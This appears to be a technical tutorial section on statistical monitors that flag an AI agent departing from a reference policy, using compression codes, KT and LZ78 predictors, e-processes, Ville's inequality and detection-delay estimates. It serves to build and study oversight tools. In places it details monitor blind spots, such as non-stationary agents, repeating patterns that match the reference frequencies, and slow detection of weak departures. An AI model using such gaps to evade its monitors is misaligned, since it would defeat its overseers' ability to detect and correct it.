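The proof uses finite memory to calculate the average number of bits per action that the reference code uses on the departed agent's log. If the reference policy depends only on the previous m symbols, that average depends only on how often each block of m + 1 symbols occurs, and these frequencies converge in a stationary ergodic source.

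These conditions exclude many cases. An agent that behaves well for a month and then stops is not stationary, nor is an attacker who keeps changing tactics. A language model that conditions on an ever-growing history does not have finite memory. The test may still catch departures in such cases, and the false-alarm bound still holds, but the theorem no longer guarantees that misses will vanish. The alphabet must also be finite because, as Ryabko notes, no code is universal for every source with infinitely many symbols.

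The KT estimator in the example is universal only for sources whose symbols are independent. Suppose an agent gets stuck repeating a fixed pattern of 20 actions, with 10 reads, 6 searches, 3 writes and 1 run. After 200 actions, its counts match the reference policy exactly, and the KT code is 10.8 bits longer than the reference code. Detecting this loop requires a code that uses the order of the actions.

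Ryabko builds one by keeping separate KT counts for each context of m previous symbols and taking a weighted average of the resulting probabilities over all values of m. The average gives the memoryless KT estimator a weight of 0.369, so its code length is at most 1.44 bits longer than that estimator's. It would still save at least 9.5 bits on the 200-action log. The average is universal for all stationary ergodic sources with a finite alphabet, and it would also eventually detect the 20-action loop.

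Agents often produce many short runs instead of one long log. Ryabko's version of the test for independent runs pools their counts but leaves out the step from the last action of one run to the first action of the next. Joining the runs end to end would add these steps, which no agent took.

A compression test can miss an anomaly until the log is very long. Ryabko and colleagues used an ordinary file archiver as the code to test linear congruential generators, which are simple formulas meant to imitate fair coin tosses. The archiver saved 9,760 bits on 400,000 bits from one generator. It saved nothing on 400,000 bits from another, but saved 202,016 bits when given 8 million. Output from two generators with a good reputation grew longer at both lengths, so the test accepted it as random.

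Yet all four generators are deterministic, so a few lines of code could reproduce those 8 million bits exactly. The length of the shortest program that prints a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity. Ryabko and colleagues prove that the test would also work with this length in place of L(x), but no algorithm can compute it. With a practical compressor, acceptance means only that the compressor detected no departure in a log as long as the one tested.

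Detecting weak departures takes especially long logs. Ryabko and Astola also simulated a related test for independence between successive bits that doesn't specify their probabilities. After a 1, the next bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, but after a 0, another 0 was more likely. When the probability of another 0 was 0.8, the test rejected independence at the 1% level with 512 bits, the shortest log they tried. At 0.6, it accepted independence with 512 bits and rejected it with 16,384, the next length they tried. At 0.505, it accepted independence with 262,144 bits and rejected it only with 8.4 million.

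### Why improbability is the wrong score

A log's low probability under the reference policy isn't enough to justify an alarm, because any particular long log is improbable if the policy is random. In the running example, a typical log of 200 actions has a probability of about 2^−330. For a fair coin, every log of n tosses has the same probability of 2^−n, as Merhav (2024) shows in *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory*, so probability alone can't distinguish a thousand heads in a row from an ordinary mixture of heads and tails.

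A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a log compressed poorly would fail for a similar reason. An agent correctly following a random policy produces logs that are hard to compress, while some of the most obvious faults make an agent easier to predict. The table compares four possible logs of 200 actions, each encoded with KT.

| Log | Reference bits | KT bits | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the reference policy (100 reads, 60 searches, 30 writes, 10 runs) | 329.5 | 340.4 | −10.8 |
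| The running departure (80, 60, 30, 30) | 396.0 | 385.0 | 11.0 |
| All four actions equally often (50 each) | 489.8 | 410.8 | 79.0 |
| Stuck in a loop of reads (200, 0, 0, 0) | 200.0 | 12.3 | 187.7 |

(Savings come from unrounded lengths.) The loop is the most obvious departure in the table, but it also has the highest reference probability and compresses best, so an alarm for improbable or poorly compressed logs would miss it. The saving detects it easily because its compressed length of 12.3 bits is far below the 200 bits that the reference policy implies.

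A monitor could raise an alarm when the reference code length is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high. That would catch the loop of reads, but not the agent repeating a pattern of 20 actions, because that agent's log has a reference code length of 329.5 bits, the same as the typical log in the table. To detect the repetition, the monitor has to compare the reference code length with the log's length under a code that learns the pattern.

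### Ziv's test and finite-state machines

Ryabko and Astola's theorem shows that misses eventually vanish, but not whether another test would miss fewer. Jacob Ziv, co-inventor of the Lempel–Ziv compressors, had proved a result on that second question in the 1980s. He worked with individual sequences, treating the data as fixed instead of as the output of a random source.

This approach needs some limit on the codes. For any given sequence, a code can be designed to represent it as the single bit 0 and every other sequence as a 1 followed by a plain copy. Ziv and Abraham Lempel therefore compared their compressor only with finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and no other memory.

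Merhav describes how Ziv applied the same limit to testing whether bits are fair coin tosses. Each competing tester is a finite-state machine that moves to a new state after every bit. It counts how often each bit value occurs in each state, and decides from those counts alone. Ziv's own test uses LZ78, the 1978 Lempel–Ziv compressor, which splits the log into phrases, each made of a previously seen phrase plus one new symbol. For example, it splits 0100011011 into 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. A log of n bits with c phrases compresses to about c log₂ c bits, and the test rejects the fair coin when

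c log₂ c < (1 − λ) n

Ziv's test is nearly the Ryabko–Astola rule with α = 2^−λn, although c log₂ c only approximates a real code length. With 1,000 bits and λ = 0.01, α is about 0.1%. For long logs, Ziv's test has the lowest probability of a missed detection among all finite-state testers whose false-alarm probability falls at least as fast as 2^−λn. The same test is optimal in this sense for every departure, so there is no need to specify which one has occurred.

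The optimality result has limited practical use because it requires the false-alarm probability to shrink exponentially as the log grows, while an operator usually wants a fixed level such as 1%. The restriction to finite-state machines also excludes testers that could do better. Merhav gives the example of a sequence that lists all binary strings in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. A very short program can generate it, but no finite-state encoder can compress it. Ziv's test would not distinguish an agent that produced this sequence from a random one.

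### Hoeffding's test on frequencies

Wassily Hoeffding's test, from the 1960s, needs no compression code. It assumes that the actions are independent. As described in *Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence* (Unnikrishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2009), it computes the KL divergence of the action frequencies in the log from the reference policy's probabilities and rejects the policy if the divergence is too large.

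In the 200-action log, the frequencies are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, which gives a divergence of 0.0755 nats. Multiplying by 200 gives 15.1 nats, or 21.8 bits, which is the saving from a code fitted to the log in hindsight. Kraft's inequality doesn't apply to this saving, because the fitted probabilities change with each log and don't form a single code. The threshold therefore has to come from the statistic's distribution under the reference policy.

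For long logs, the number of actions times the divergence in nats approximately follows half a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the size of the alphabet. Chance makes each action's count differ a little from its expected value, and the statistic is roughly the sum of the squares of these differences after scaling. Because the counts must sum to the length of the log, only k − 1 of them can vary freely. Each of these adds 1/2 to both the mean and the variance, so both equal (k − 1)/2.

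With four actions, the 1% threshold is 5.67 nats, and the log scores 15.1. According to the approximation, an agent that followed the reference policy would score that high about once in 800,000 logs. The KT test guarantees only that such an agent's logs would show an 11.0-bit saving at most about once in 2,000 logs. Hoeffding's test is therefore more sensitive here, but its false-alarm level is approximate, it assumes independent actions, and it would miss the repeating 20-action pattern.

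Its advantage shrinks as the alphabet grows. With 42 symbols, the number Cho and colleagues used for their telecom agent, the mean under the reference policy rises to 20.5 nats and the 1% threshold to about 32.5. A departure with the same divergence of 0.0755 nats would score about 35.6 on average after 200 actions, only 3 nats above the threshold. (With so many symbols, 200 actions may be too few for the approximation to hold well.) Raising the threshold corrects for the higher mean but not for the larger variance, which can hide a real departure.

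Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2024), in *On the Second-Order Asymptotics of the Hoeffding Test and Other Divergence Tests*, calculate how much this noise weakens Hoeffding's test compared with the best possible test for a known departure. As the log grows, the probability of a missed detection falls at the same exponential rate in both tests. However, the exponent is reduced by a term proportional to the square root of the log's length, and the reduction is larger for Hoeffding's test. At a 1% false-alarm level, the multiplier on this term is 2.33 for the best test, 3.37 for Hoeffding's test with four symbols and 8.06 with 42.

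Merging symbols reduces the noise, because the variance depends on the number of merged groups, but it also hides any departure within a group. Unnikrishnan and colleagues propose searching only a family of alternatives with d adjustable parameters, so that the variance grows with d instead of the size of the alphabet. This works well if the family contains an alternative close to the real departure, so the operator again needs some idea of how the agent might go wrong.

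## Testing after every action

The operator runs the compression test once, on a log whose length is fixed in advance, and the proof of the false-alarm bound covers only that length. A live monitor has to test the growing log after every action, which requires a bound that covers every length at once. For the KT estimator and many other codes, a slightly different proof gives such a bound with the same threshold.

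### The running score

The monitor keeps a score S, which starts at one. After each action x, it multiplies the score by

q(x | history) / p(x | history)

Here p is the action's reference probability, and q is the probability a universal predictor gave the action before it happened. The base-2 logarithm of the score is the number of bits the predictor's code has saved so far, which is the saving from the compression test computed one action at a time.

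As with a known departure, the p's cancel when we take the expected value of each factor under the reference policy, leaving the sum of the q's over the actions that this policy allows. This sum is at most one, and it is less than one only if the predictor assigns some probability to other actions. This holds after any history and for any predictor that fixes its probabilities before the action. So under the reference policy, the expected next score is never higher than the current one. Probabilists call such a process a supermartingale, or a martingale if the two are always equal.

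In the gambling interpretation from the first section, a unit staked on read pays 2 if the agent reads, and a unit staked on run pays 20 if the agent runs code. Before each action, the gambler divides all their money among the four actions in the proportions q. The KT estimator starts with a quarter on each, so the gambler has 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 units after a first read or 0.25 × 20 = 5 units after a first run. Ramdas and colleagues emphasize that the gambler can stop, continue or change strategy at any point. At fair odds, none of these choices produces an expected profit.

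### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville's 1939 inequality applies to any nonnegative supermartingale that starts at one, such as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds. The probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when its score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm level of 5% and 100 for 1%.

The proof is short. Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as their wealth reaches 1/α. From then on their wealth stays constant, which is also a fair bet, so their expected wealth after n actions is still at most one. If they have stopped, they have at least 1/α, and if they haven't, they have at least zero. Therefore

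1 ≥ expected wealth after n actions ≥ (1/α) × P(alarm within n actions)

The probability of an alarm within n actions is thus at most α for every n, so it is also at most α for a run of unlimited length.

The same argument works for any stopping rule, so the expected score is at most one whichever rule the operator uses, which makes the score an e-process.

Testing after every action uses the same threshold as testing a finished log once. The live monitor flags every log that would fail the KT test at its final length, and may flag it earlier. The threshold can stay the same because the bound is very conservative at any single length. For example, a well-behaved four-action agent cannot trigger a 5% alarm with its first action, since even a run scores only 5. Its first two actions can trigger the alarm only if both are runs, which happens in one log in 400. By contrast, the repeated p-value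 test described earlier already has a 5% chance of a false alarm on the first action.

Over a long run, the bound is often close to the actual rate. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* reports a simulation with a fair coin as the reference and a coin that lands heads 65% of the time as the alternative. The likelihood ratio reached 20 within 500 tosses in 4.2% of 10,000 simulated runs of the fair coin, compared with a bound of 5%.

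### The algorithm, worked by hand

1. Fix the alphabet, the reference policy, the predictor and α, and set the score to one.
2. Before the next action, compute its probabilities under the reference policy and under the predictor.
3. When the action arrives, multiply the score by the predictor's probability for it and divide by the reference probability.
4. If the score is at least 1/α, raise an alarm.
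5. Otherwise, update the predictor with the new action and go back to step 2.

Software should add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product over thousands of actions can become too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

In the first section, we scored the log "read, read, run, search" with the likelihood ratio for a known departure. Suppose the agent's next two actions are "run" and "read". The last column extends that likelihood ratio to these actions for comparison.

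| Action | KT probability | Reference probability | Factor | KT score | Score with the departure known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.5/2 = 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| read | 1.5/3 = 0.500 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| run | 0.5/4 = 0.125 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.92 |
| search | 0.5/5 = 0.100 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 1.92 |
| run | 1.5/6 = 0.250 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 2.08 | 5.76 |
| read | 2.5/7 = 0.357 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.49 | 4.61 |

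The second run's factor is twice the first's because the predictor's data now include a code run. The search's factor is only 1/3 because the KT estimator has no earlier searches to count, so it gives the action a third of its reference probability. Early mistakes like these happen because the test doesn't specify in advance how the agent will depart from the reference.

After six actions the score is 1.49, far below the 5% threshold of 20. If the next two actions are also runs, the score rises to 9.3 and then 72, and the monitor raises an alarm at the eighth action. The likelihood ratio for the known departure would reach only 41 by then, because that alternative assigns runs a probability of only 15%, while the KT estimator has adapted to an agent that runs code far more often.

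On the 200-action log from the previous section, the final KT score is about 2,000, regardless of the order of the actions. The order affects only how soon the score reaches the threshold. On a typical 200-action log from a well-behaved agent, the score ends at about 1/1,800, which makes a late departure slow to detect.

### Predictors that use hindsight

The proof requires the predictor to assign its probabilities before each action. Fitting a model to the log and then scoring the same log with it breaks this rule. If the agent's first action is to run code, the best-fitting model gives that action a probability of 1, and the ratio to the reference is 1/0.05 = 20. A well-behaved agent would trigger a 5% alarm on its first action one time in twenty, and later actions would add more false alarms. In the coin simulation from *Bayes, E-values and Testing*, refitting the coin's bias after every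 toss raised the false-alarm rate from 4.2% to 22.5%.

Fitting the model only to earlier actions makes the score valid again, but with simple fitting the score can get stuck at zero. After a single read, the best-fitting model gives every other action probability zero. The next search then multiplies the score by zero, and no later action can raise it. The extra half in the KT formula prevents this by giving unseen actions some probability.

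Any predictor that assigns a probability to every possible next action qualifies, including a neural network that keeps learning during the run. As with several compressors, the operator can average valid scores using weights fixed in advance, but the highest of them is usually not a valid score. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* gives the example of two gamblers, one betting everything on heads and the other on tails. After one fair toss, one of them always has 2 units, so the higher score has an expected value of 2.

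The operator can also replace the predictor mid-run, as long as the decision uses only past actions. The new predictor's factors multiply the existing score. Rescoring earlier actions with the new predictor would again use hindsight.

### Why compressed lengths may not qualify

The obvious score for a log is 2^−L divided by the log's reference probability, where L is the compressed length of the whole log. Kraft's inequality limits the sum of 2^−L over all logs of a given length. This is enough for a single test, but not for testing after every action, because the code can still give short compressed lengths to different logs at each log length.

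One such code uses its first bit to show whether the log ends in two runs. If it does, the code omits those runs and encodes the rest with the reference code. Otherwise, it encodes the whole log with the reference code. A decoder that knows the log's length can always recover the log, so the code is lossless. When the log ends in two runs, omitting them saves 8.64 bits and the first bit adds one, so the net saving is 7.64 bits and the score is 200.

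A well-behaved agent runs code 5% of the time, so at any fixed length its log ends in two code runs with probability 1/400, or 0.25%. A single test that raises an alarm on this ending therefore has a false alarm rate well below 5%. But the agent will eventually run code twice in a row, so a monitor that repeats the test after every action is certain to raise a false alarm, after 420 actions on average.

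*Bayes, E-values and Testing* gives a criterion for ruling out such codes. For any log x and possible next action a, the code implies the next-action probability

q(a | x) = 2^[L(x) − L(xa)]

where xa is the log with a added. According to the paper, the score is an e-process if and only if these values add up to at most one after every log. For the code above, the sum is far too high after a log that ends in a single run, because adding another run shortens the code.

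The "if" part is correct, and it is the useful part for designing a monitor. The "only if" part depends on the paper's definition of an e-process as a supermartingale. Ramdas and colleagues use a wider definition, under which the score only has to stay at or below a supermartingale. Suppose a code uses one bit more than the reference code on the first action, one bit fewer on the second, and the same number on every later action. Its score is 0.5 after the first action and 1 from the second onwards. The implied probabilities at the second action add up to 2, so the code fails the criterion, but its score never exceeds 1, so it cannot cause a false alarm. Under this definition, the criterion is therefore sufficient but not necessary, even with a single reference policy.

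### The normalized maximum likelihood code

The paper's main counterexample is the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code, which has the smallest possible worst-case redundancy at a given length. For coin tosses, it takes each log's probability under the coin that fits it best, then divides by the sum of these probabilities over all logs of the same length so that the results add up to one. The sum is 2 for one toss, 2.5 for two and 2.889 for three.

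The running score breaks because the total changes with log length. At length two, the log 01 has probability 0.25/2.5 = 0.100. At length three, its continuations 010 and 011 each have probability 0.0513, or 0.1026 together. The implied next-toss probabilities after 01 therefore add up to 1.026 rather than 1, so the code fails the criterion.

The NML score also fails the wider definition, that of an e-process, which requires an expected score of at most 1 under any stopping rule. Suppose the operator stops after two tosses if they match and after three if they don't. With a fair coin as the reference, the expected score at stopping is the sum of the NML probabilities of the six logs at which the operator could stop, which is 0.4 + 0.4 + 4 × 0.0513 = 1.005.

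The increase in false alarms is small in this case. For a log of n tosses, the KT estimator assigns at least 1/(2√n) of the best-fitting coin's probability, while NML assigns at most about 0.8/√n of it. The NML score is therefore never more than 1.6 times the KT score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1.6α, or 8% when α is 5%.

The paper also calculates that the NML probability of a second 0 after a first falls from 0.800 when two tosses are planned to 0.785 when seven are planned. It concludes that NML cannot be split into valid next-toss probabilities. That is too strong for a run with a fixed maximum length, because the operator can take the NML code for that length and find each next-toss probability by adding up the probabilities of all the logs that could still follow. This gives a valid score up to the planned end. An agent monitor usually has no planned end, so the KT estimator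 is the safer choice.

### Using an ordinary compressor safely

One remedy is to use the model inside the compressor instead of the compressed file. Many compressors assign probabilities to the possible next symbols before encoding each one. If the monitor can read those probabilities and they add up to one, it can use them as q.

The operator can also divide the false-alarm level α among the checks. *The time-adaptive statistical testing for random number generators* (Ryabko, 2020) divides α among several tests, so the chance that any of them rejects a good generator is at most α. The same reasoning applies to one test repeated at different times. The operator could give check j the share α/[j(j + 1)], because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 and so on adds up to one. The alarm threshold at that check is then j(j + 1)/α.

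The saving needed to raise an alarm depends on how often the monitor checks. At the 5% level, a monitor that checks after every action needs a saving of 19.6 bits at action 200, so it would not raise an alarm for the 11.0 bits in the running example. A monitor that checks every 50 actions makes its fourth check at action 200 and needs only 8.6 bits, so it would raise an alarm, but its next check may be up to 50 actions away.

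Some compression formats need no such correction. DEFLATE, the format inside zip and gzip files, marks the end of its data, so no complete stream is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality therefore applies to logs of all lengths together, and the proof from the previous section bounds the probability of ever raising an alarm by α, provided the monitor counts the bits of the end marker. A DEFLATE compressor produces its output in bursts and often fails the next-action criterion, but its score is still an e-process in the wider sense.

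### Why the environment cancels

Nobody knows the probabilities of the tool results, error messages and web pages in an agent's history, but they cancel from the likelihood ratio. The monitor therefore doesn't need them as long as the predictor and the reference policy both score only the agent's actions.

Gauthier and colleagues prove the corresponding fact about expected values by first fixing the state. In any given state, the expected factor under the reference policy is one, so the average over states is also one, however likely each state is. For example, a reference policy may run code 5% of the time after a passed test and 30% after a failed one. The monitor uses the probabilities for whichever result occurred, so the false-alarm bound is the same whether tests fail once a month or every hour.

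If a monitor compresses the whole transcript, including the tool results, but uses only action probabilities in the denominator, it will almost never raise an alarm, because every tool result it encodes lowers the score. A page of tool output that takes 1,000 bits to encode divides the score by 2^1000, and no realistic number of suspicious actions could offset that. The monitor still satisfies the false-alarm bound, but it is useless for detecting anomalies.

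The opposite mistake, giving the predictor information about the next action that the reference probability doesn't account for, causes false alarms. Suppose an agent writes "I will now run the tests" before it acts, and the reference probability of running them is 0.05, averaged over all the reasoning the agent might have written. A predictor that uses the sentence could give that action a probability of 0.95 and multiply the score by 19, although the agent is behaving normally. Either both probabilities must take the reasoning into account, or the predictor must not use it. A predictor that uses less information than the reference policy, such as the KT estimator, which uses only action counts, is always safe.

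### Monitoring players in simulated games

Gauthier and colleagues apply this type of score to games in which the reference policy gives each player's move probabilities in each state. A monitor for n players raises an alarm when any player's score reaches n/α, so the threshold for three players at the 5% level is 60.

When the deviation is unknown, a monitor can use a weighted average of the likelihood ratios for several candidate deviations. This average is at least as large as the correct candidate's ratio multiplied by its weight. With five equally weighted candidates, it is at least a fifth of the correct candidate's ratio, so the monitor loses at most ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats of evidence by not knowing which candidate is correct. The KT score is the same kind of average, taken over every possible set of fixed action probabilities.

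The monitor should multiply each candidate's ratios over the whole log before averaging across candidates. For repeated games, Gauthier and colleagues also describe a version that averages the ratios for each action and then multiplies the averages. That version is also valid, but its weights never shift toward the candidate that fits the log better. Suppose one candidate for the four-action agent replaces half its searches with writes, and another replaces all its writes with searches. With equal weights, their average probabilities equal those of the reference policy. The product of the per-action averages would therefore stay at one, while the average of the two full products would grow if the agent followed either candidate.

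The first experiment is a soccer game on a 5 × 4 grid, in which an attacker tries to carry the ball past a defender whose moves fail a quarter of the time. The reference policy is a computed equilibrium mixed with 5% random play, so that no move has a reference probability of zero. The attacker that departs from this policy mixes it with a timid one, which cuts the probability of advancing by 90% and retreats or waits instead. The weight ε on the timid policy ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, with 150 simulated trials at each value and an alarm threshold of 20.

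The average detection delay grew roughly in proportion to 1/ε², as the theory predicts for small departures, because the KL divergence of a small departure is proportional to the square of its size. In the running example, halving the departure gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 and reduces the divergence from 0.0755 to 0.0219 nats per action, a factor of 3.4. The factor gets closer to four as departures get smaller.

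The soccer experiment confirms how the delay scales but not its predicted size, because the researchers set the theoretical curve to match the measured delay at ε = 0.5. That departure is also very easy to detect. With a clear path to the goal, the reference policy retreats about 1% of the time and the attacker that departs from it about 23%, so a retreat on the first move can trigger the alarm by itself. The monitor also had access to both the timid policy and ε.

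In the second experiment, the monitor has less information. Three predators hunt one prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and the monitor watches one of the predators. The reference policy chooses each of five moves with probability 0.2. A predator that departs from this policy mixes these random moves with a policy of chasing the prey, with a weight between 0.05 and 0.8. The monitor is not given the weight, so it averages over five candidates (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). Five of the seven weights tested were not among these candidates, but the detection delay still followed the 1/ε² pattern.

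This is good evidence that the monitor can average over the size of a departure. It is little evidence that the monitor can detect unknown *kinds* of departure, because every candidate chases the prey. A predator that fled from the prey would make the score fall, since all five candidates assign moves away from the prey a lower probability than the reference policy does. In both games, the researchers also knew the reference policy exactly, which is rarely possible with a language model.

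In one logged run of the predator game, the score reached 30.2 after eight actions, above the threshold of 20. The predator then moved away from the prey and waited for a turn, and the score fell to 8.4 and then 4.5. The alarm at the eighth action remains valid because Ville's inequality limits how often the score *ever* reaches the threshold. An operator who first checked after the ninth action would have seen 8.4 and missed the alarm.

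## Choosing the code and estimating how long detection takes

Ville's inequality limits false alarms for any valid predictor, even one that predicts badly. The choice of predictor, or equivalently of code, determines how soon a real departure triggers the alarm. An operator can estimate this delay in advance with a short calculation.

### The planning rule

Suppose the agent departs from the reference policy at its first action. Each action then adds the KL divergence to the log-likelihood ratio on average, and the universal code's score falls short of that ratio by the redundancy. After n actions,

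ln(score) ≈ n × KL − redundancy

The monitor raises an alarm when this reaches ln(1/α), which is 4.61 nats for a false-alarm level of 1%. If the departure is known in advance, the redundancy is zero. In the running example, where the divergence is 0.0755 nats per action, the alarm then takes about 4.61/0.0755 = 61 actions.

No valid test can do better on average, provided it is certain to catch the departure eventually. Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, sketches the proof for independent actions. Each action contributes KL nats of evidence on average, so the log at the time of the alarm contains the average delay times KL. The alarm itself is also an observation. It has probability one under the departure and at most α under the reference policy, which makes it worth at least ln(1/α) nats. Anything computed from a log contains at most as much evidence as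 the log does, for the same reason that merging symbols never raises the KL divergence. Therefore

average delay ≥ ln(1/α) / KL

(The proviso matters. A monitor that ignores the agent and raises an alarm at the first action with probability 1% has a valid false-alarm level and no delay, but it misses 99% of departures.)

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves a version of the bound for individual runs. As α shrinks, the delay divided by ln(1/α) cannot converge to a value below 1/KL, so even a lucky run does not beat the bound when the operator demands very strong evidence.

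At ordinary levels of α, luck matters a good deal. Sreedharan and Sharma (2013), in *Nonparametric Decentralized Sequential Detection via Universal Source Coding*, prove a limit theorem for the delay. Applied to the likelihood ratio for a known departure, it gives a standard deviation of

√[variance × ln(1/α) / KL³]

where the variance is that of a single action's log-likelihood ratio. Here the variance is 0.195, so the standard deviation is about 46 actions. An operator who plans for 61 should expect some departures to take well over 100.

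The score also tends to overshoot the threshold, so Gauthier and colleagues add the largest possible step to ln(1/α). In the example, that step is ln 3 = 1.10 nats, for a code run, so the average delay with a known departure is between 61 and 76 actions.

### The price of generality

For the KT estimator, the average redundancy over a long log is approximately

(k − 1)/2 × ln(n/2πe) + ln[Γ(1/2)^k / Γ(k/2)]

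where k is the size of the alphabet. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and Γ(1/2) is √π. *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) uses the two-symbol case, ½ ln(n/2πe) + ln π, and *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) has the constant for larger alphabets. With four actions the formula becomes 1.5 ln(n/17.08) + 2.29 nats.

The first term is the extra code length from having to learn the action probabilities. An alphabet of k actions has k − 1 free probabilities, since they must add up to one, and each adds about half the logarithm of the number of actions in the log. Ryabko reports Krichevsky's proof that no predictor can reduce this total by more than a constant for every memoryless source.

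A first-order Markov version keeps separate KT counts for each previous action, so it has 12 free probabilities to learn, three for each of the four actions. Over 290 actions of the running departure, about 116 follow a read, 87 follow a search, and 43.5 follow each of the other two. Applying the formula to each set of counts gives 5.16 + 4.73 + 3.69 + 3.69 ≈ 17.3 nats of redundancy.

| Code | Actions n | Evidence, n × 0.0755 | Redundancy | Log score |
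|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure known | 61 | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |
| KT estimator | 132 | 9.97 | 5.36 | 4.61 |
| First-order Markov KT | 290 | 21.90 | 17.28 | 4.63 |

So the delay is about 61 actions if the departure is known, 130 with the KT estimator and 290 with the first-order version. These figures are approximate because they come from putting averages into a formula meant for long logs, and they leave out the jump past the threshold and the variation between runs.

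(The 200-action log in the compression test had a KT redundancy of 10.8 bits, or 7.5 nats, while the formula gives 6.0. That log matched the departure's proportions exactly. A real log from the same agent would differ from them by chance, and the KT estimator adapts to the difference, which is worth 1.5 nats on average.)

Shekhar proves that the KT test is optimal in the limit, meaning that the ratio of its average delay to the lower bound approaches one as α goes to zero. The ratio falls slowly, and the planning rule puts it at about 2.2 for α = 0.01, 1.5 for α = 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 for α = 10⁻¹². At α = 0.01, more than half of the evidence in the log goes toward estimating what the departure is.

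### When the order of actions matters

For the departure in the running example, the first-order code takes about 160 extra actions to learn that the previous action is irrelevant. But an agent that repeats its last action with probability 0.2 and otherwise follows the reference policy has the same long-run action frequencies as that policy, so the memoryless KT score keeps falling and will probably never trigger an alarm. A code that uses the previous action can still gain 0.047 nats per action from this departure. The lower bound on detection time is 98 actions, and the first-order code needs roughly 510.

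As with several compressors, the monitor can average the two scores instead of choosing between them. With equal weights, this loses at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats compared with the better score. The delay rises from about 132 to 143 actions for the running departure and from 510 to 530 for the repeating agent. This small added delay protects against choosing the worse score, so there is little reason to run a single fixed order on its own.

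A fixed-order model also keeps more counts than it needs when only some contexts require the longer history. Suppose the agent's next action depends on its last action, and on the one before that only if the last action was a run. A second-order model keeps 16 sets of counts, with 48 free probabilities. Seven sets, with 21 free probabilities, would be enough: one each for read, search and write as the last action, and four for the possible actions before a run.

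Context-tree weighting averages over all such arrangements up to a chosen depth. It stores KT counts in a tree, where each level goes one action further back. At every node above the bottom level, it averages the node's own KT probability and the product of its branches' probabilities, giving each a weight of one half. With a depth of two, the arrangement above involves five such nodes, so its weight is 1/2⁵ and averaging adds at most 5 bits, or 3.5 nats, to its code length. On a long log, learning 27 unnecessary probabilities would add much more. Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, note that the method is universal for sources whose memory fits in a tree of limited depth.

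### LZ78 and its probability version

LZ78 needs no maximum depth, because its contexts grow with the log. Suppose the agent takes these 12 actions: read, read, run, search, run, read, read, run, read, read, run, search. LZ78 ends each phrase as soon as it differs from every earlier phrase, then starts a new one.

| Phrase | Actions | How LZ78 describes it | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | new action | 2 |
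| 2 | read, run | phrase 1 + run | 3 |
| 3 | search | new action | 4 |
| 4 | run | new action | 4 |
| 5 | read, read | phrase 1 + read | 5 |
| 6 | run, read | phrase 4 + read | 5 |
| 7 | read, run, search | phrase 2 + search | 5 |

The bit counts come from the formula in Sreedharan and Sharma, which gives phrase i a length of log₂(4i) bits, rounded up, when there are four actions. They add up to 28 bits. Writing each action as a two-bit number would take only 24, so LZ78 has not yet compressed the sequence. The reference code takes 26.8 bits and the KT code takes 22.9.

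This code length also changes only when a phrase ends, but the monitor needs a probability for every action. Sagan and Weissman compute one from KT counts kept at each node of the phrase tree. The context for the next action is the part of the current phrase already completed. For example, the eleventh action is a run that follows a read in phrase 7. Two earlier phrases continued after an initial read, one with a run and one with a read, so the predicted probability of a run is 1.5/4 = 0.375. Coding all 12 actions with these predictions takes 24.0 bits, four fewer than the LZ78 code. At each step, the probabilities of the possible next actions sum to one, so they satisfy the criterion for a valid running score.

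Sagan and Weissman prove that, per action, this version's code length approaches that of LZ78 on every sequence. In the limit, it also matches or beats every finite-state predictor. It does strictly better in one of their examples, where each phrase repeats the previous phrase and adds one random bit. The new information becomes a vanishing share of the sequence, so the LZ78 version's code length per bit goes to zero, while every Markov predictor's is still one bit.

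The guarantee also covers agents with hidden modes. An agent might switch between exploring and debugging, with different action probabilities in each, while the log records only the actions. *A Self-contained Analysis of the Lempel-Ziv Compression Algorithm* (Sudan and Xiang, 2019) proves that LZ78 is universal for such hidden Markov models if the agent can get from any mode to any other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period. The theorem shows that compression is good for all logs beyond some length, but it does not give a length to use for planning.

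That length can be very large. According to Sreedharan and Sharma, the redundancy per symbol shrinks like (log n)/n for the KT estimator but only like 1/log n for LZ78. The score can recover its early losses only once the redundancy per action falls below the KL divergence, which is 0.109 bits in the running example. This would take about 580 actions if the LZ78 redundancy were exactly 1/log₂ n bits per action, and 580², or about 335,000, if it were twice as large. The real constant depends on the alphabet. At that point the score would only be back at one, and an alarm would require more actions.

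### LZ78 and KT in simulations

Sreedharan and Sharma compared the two codes on tasks where the null distribution is known and the alternative is not. One motivation was cognitive radio, in which a device listens for a licensed user before it transmits. The device has to conclude quickly that a channel is free, so their test also needs to accept the null hypothesis. They subtract λ/2 from the log score at each observation, where λ is the smallest KL divergence worth detecting. The score then drifts down under the null and up under any departure of at least that size.

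The subtraction delays alarms. For a departure with a divergence of exactly λ, it halves the upward drift, which doubles the delay. It would raise the bound in the running example from 61 actions to 122. A monitor that never needs to accept the reference policy can leave the subtraction out.

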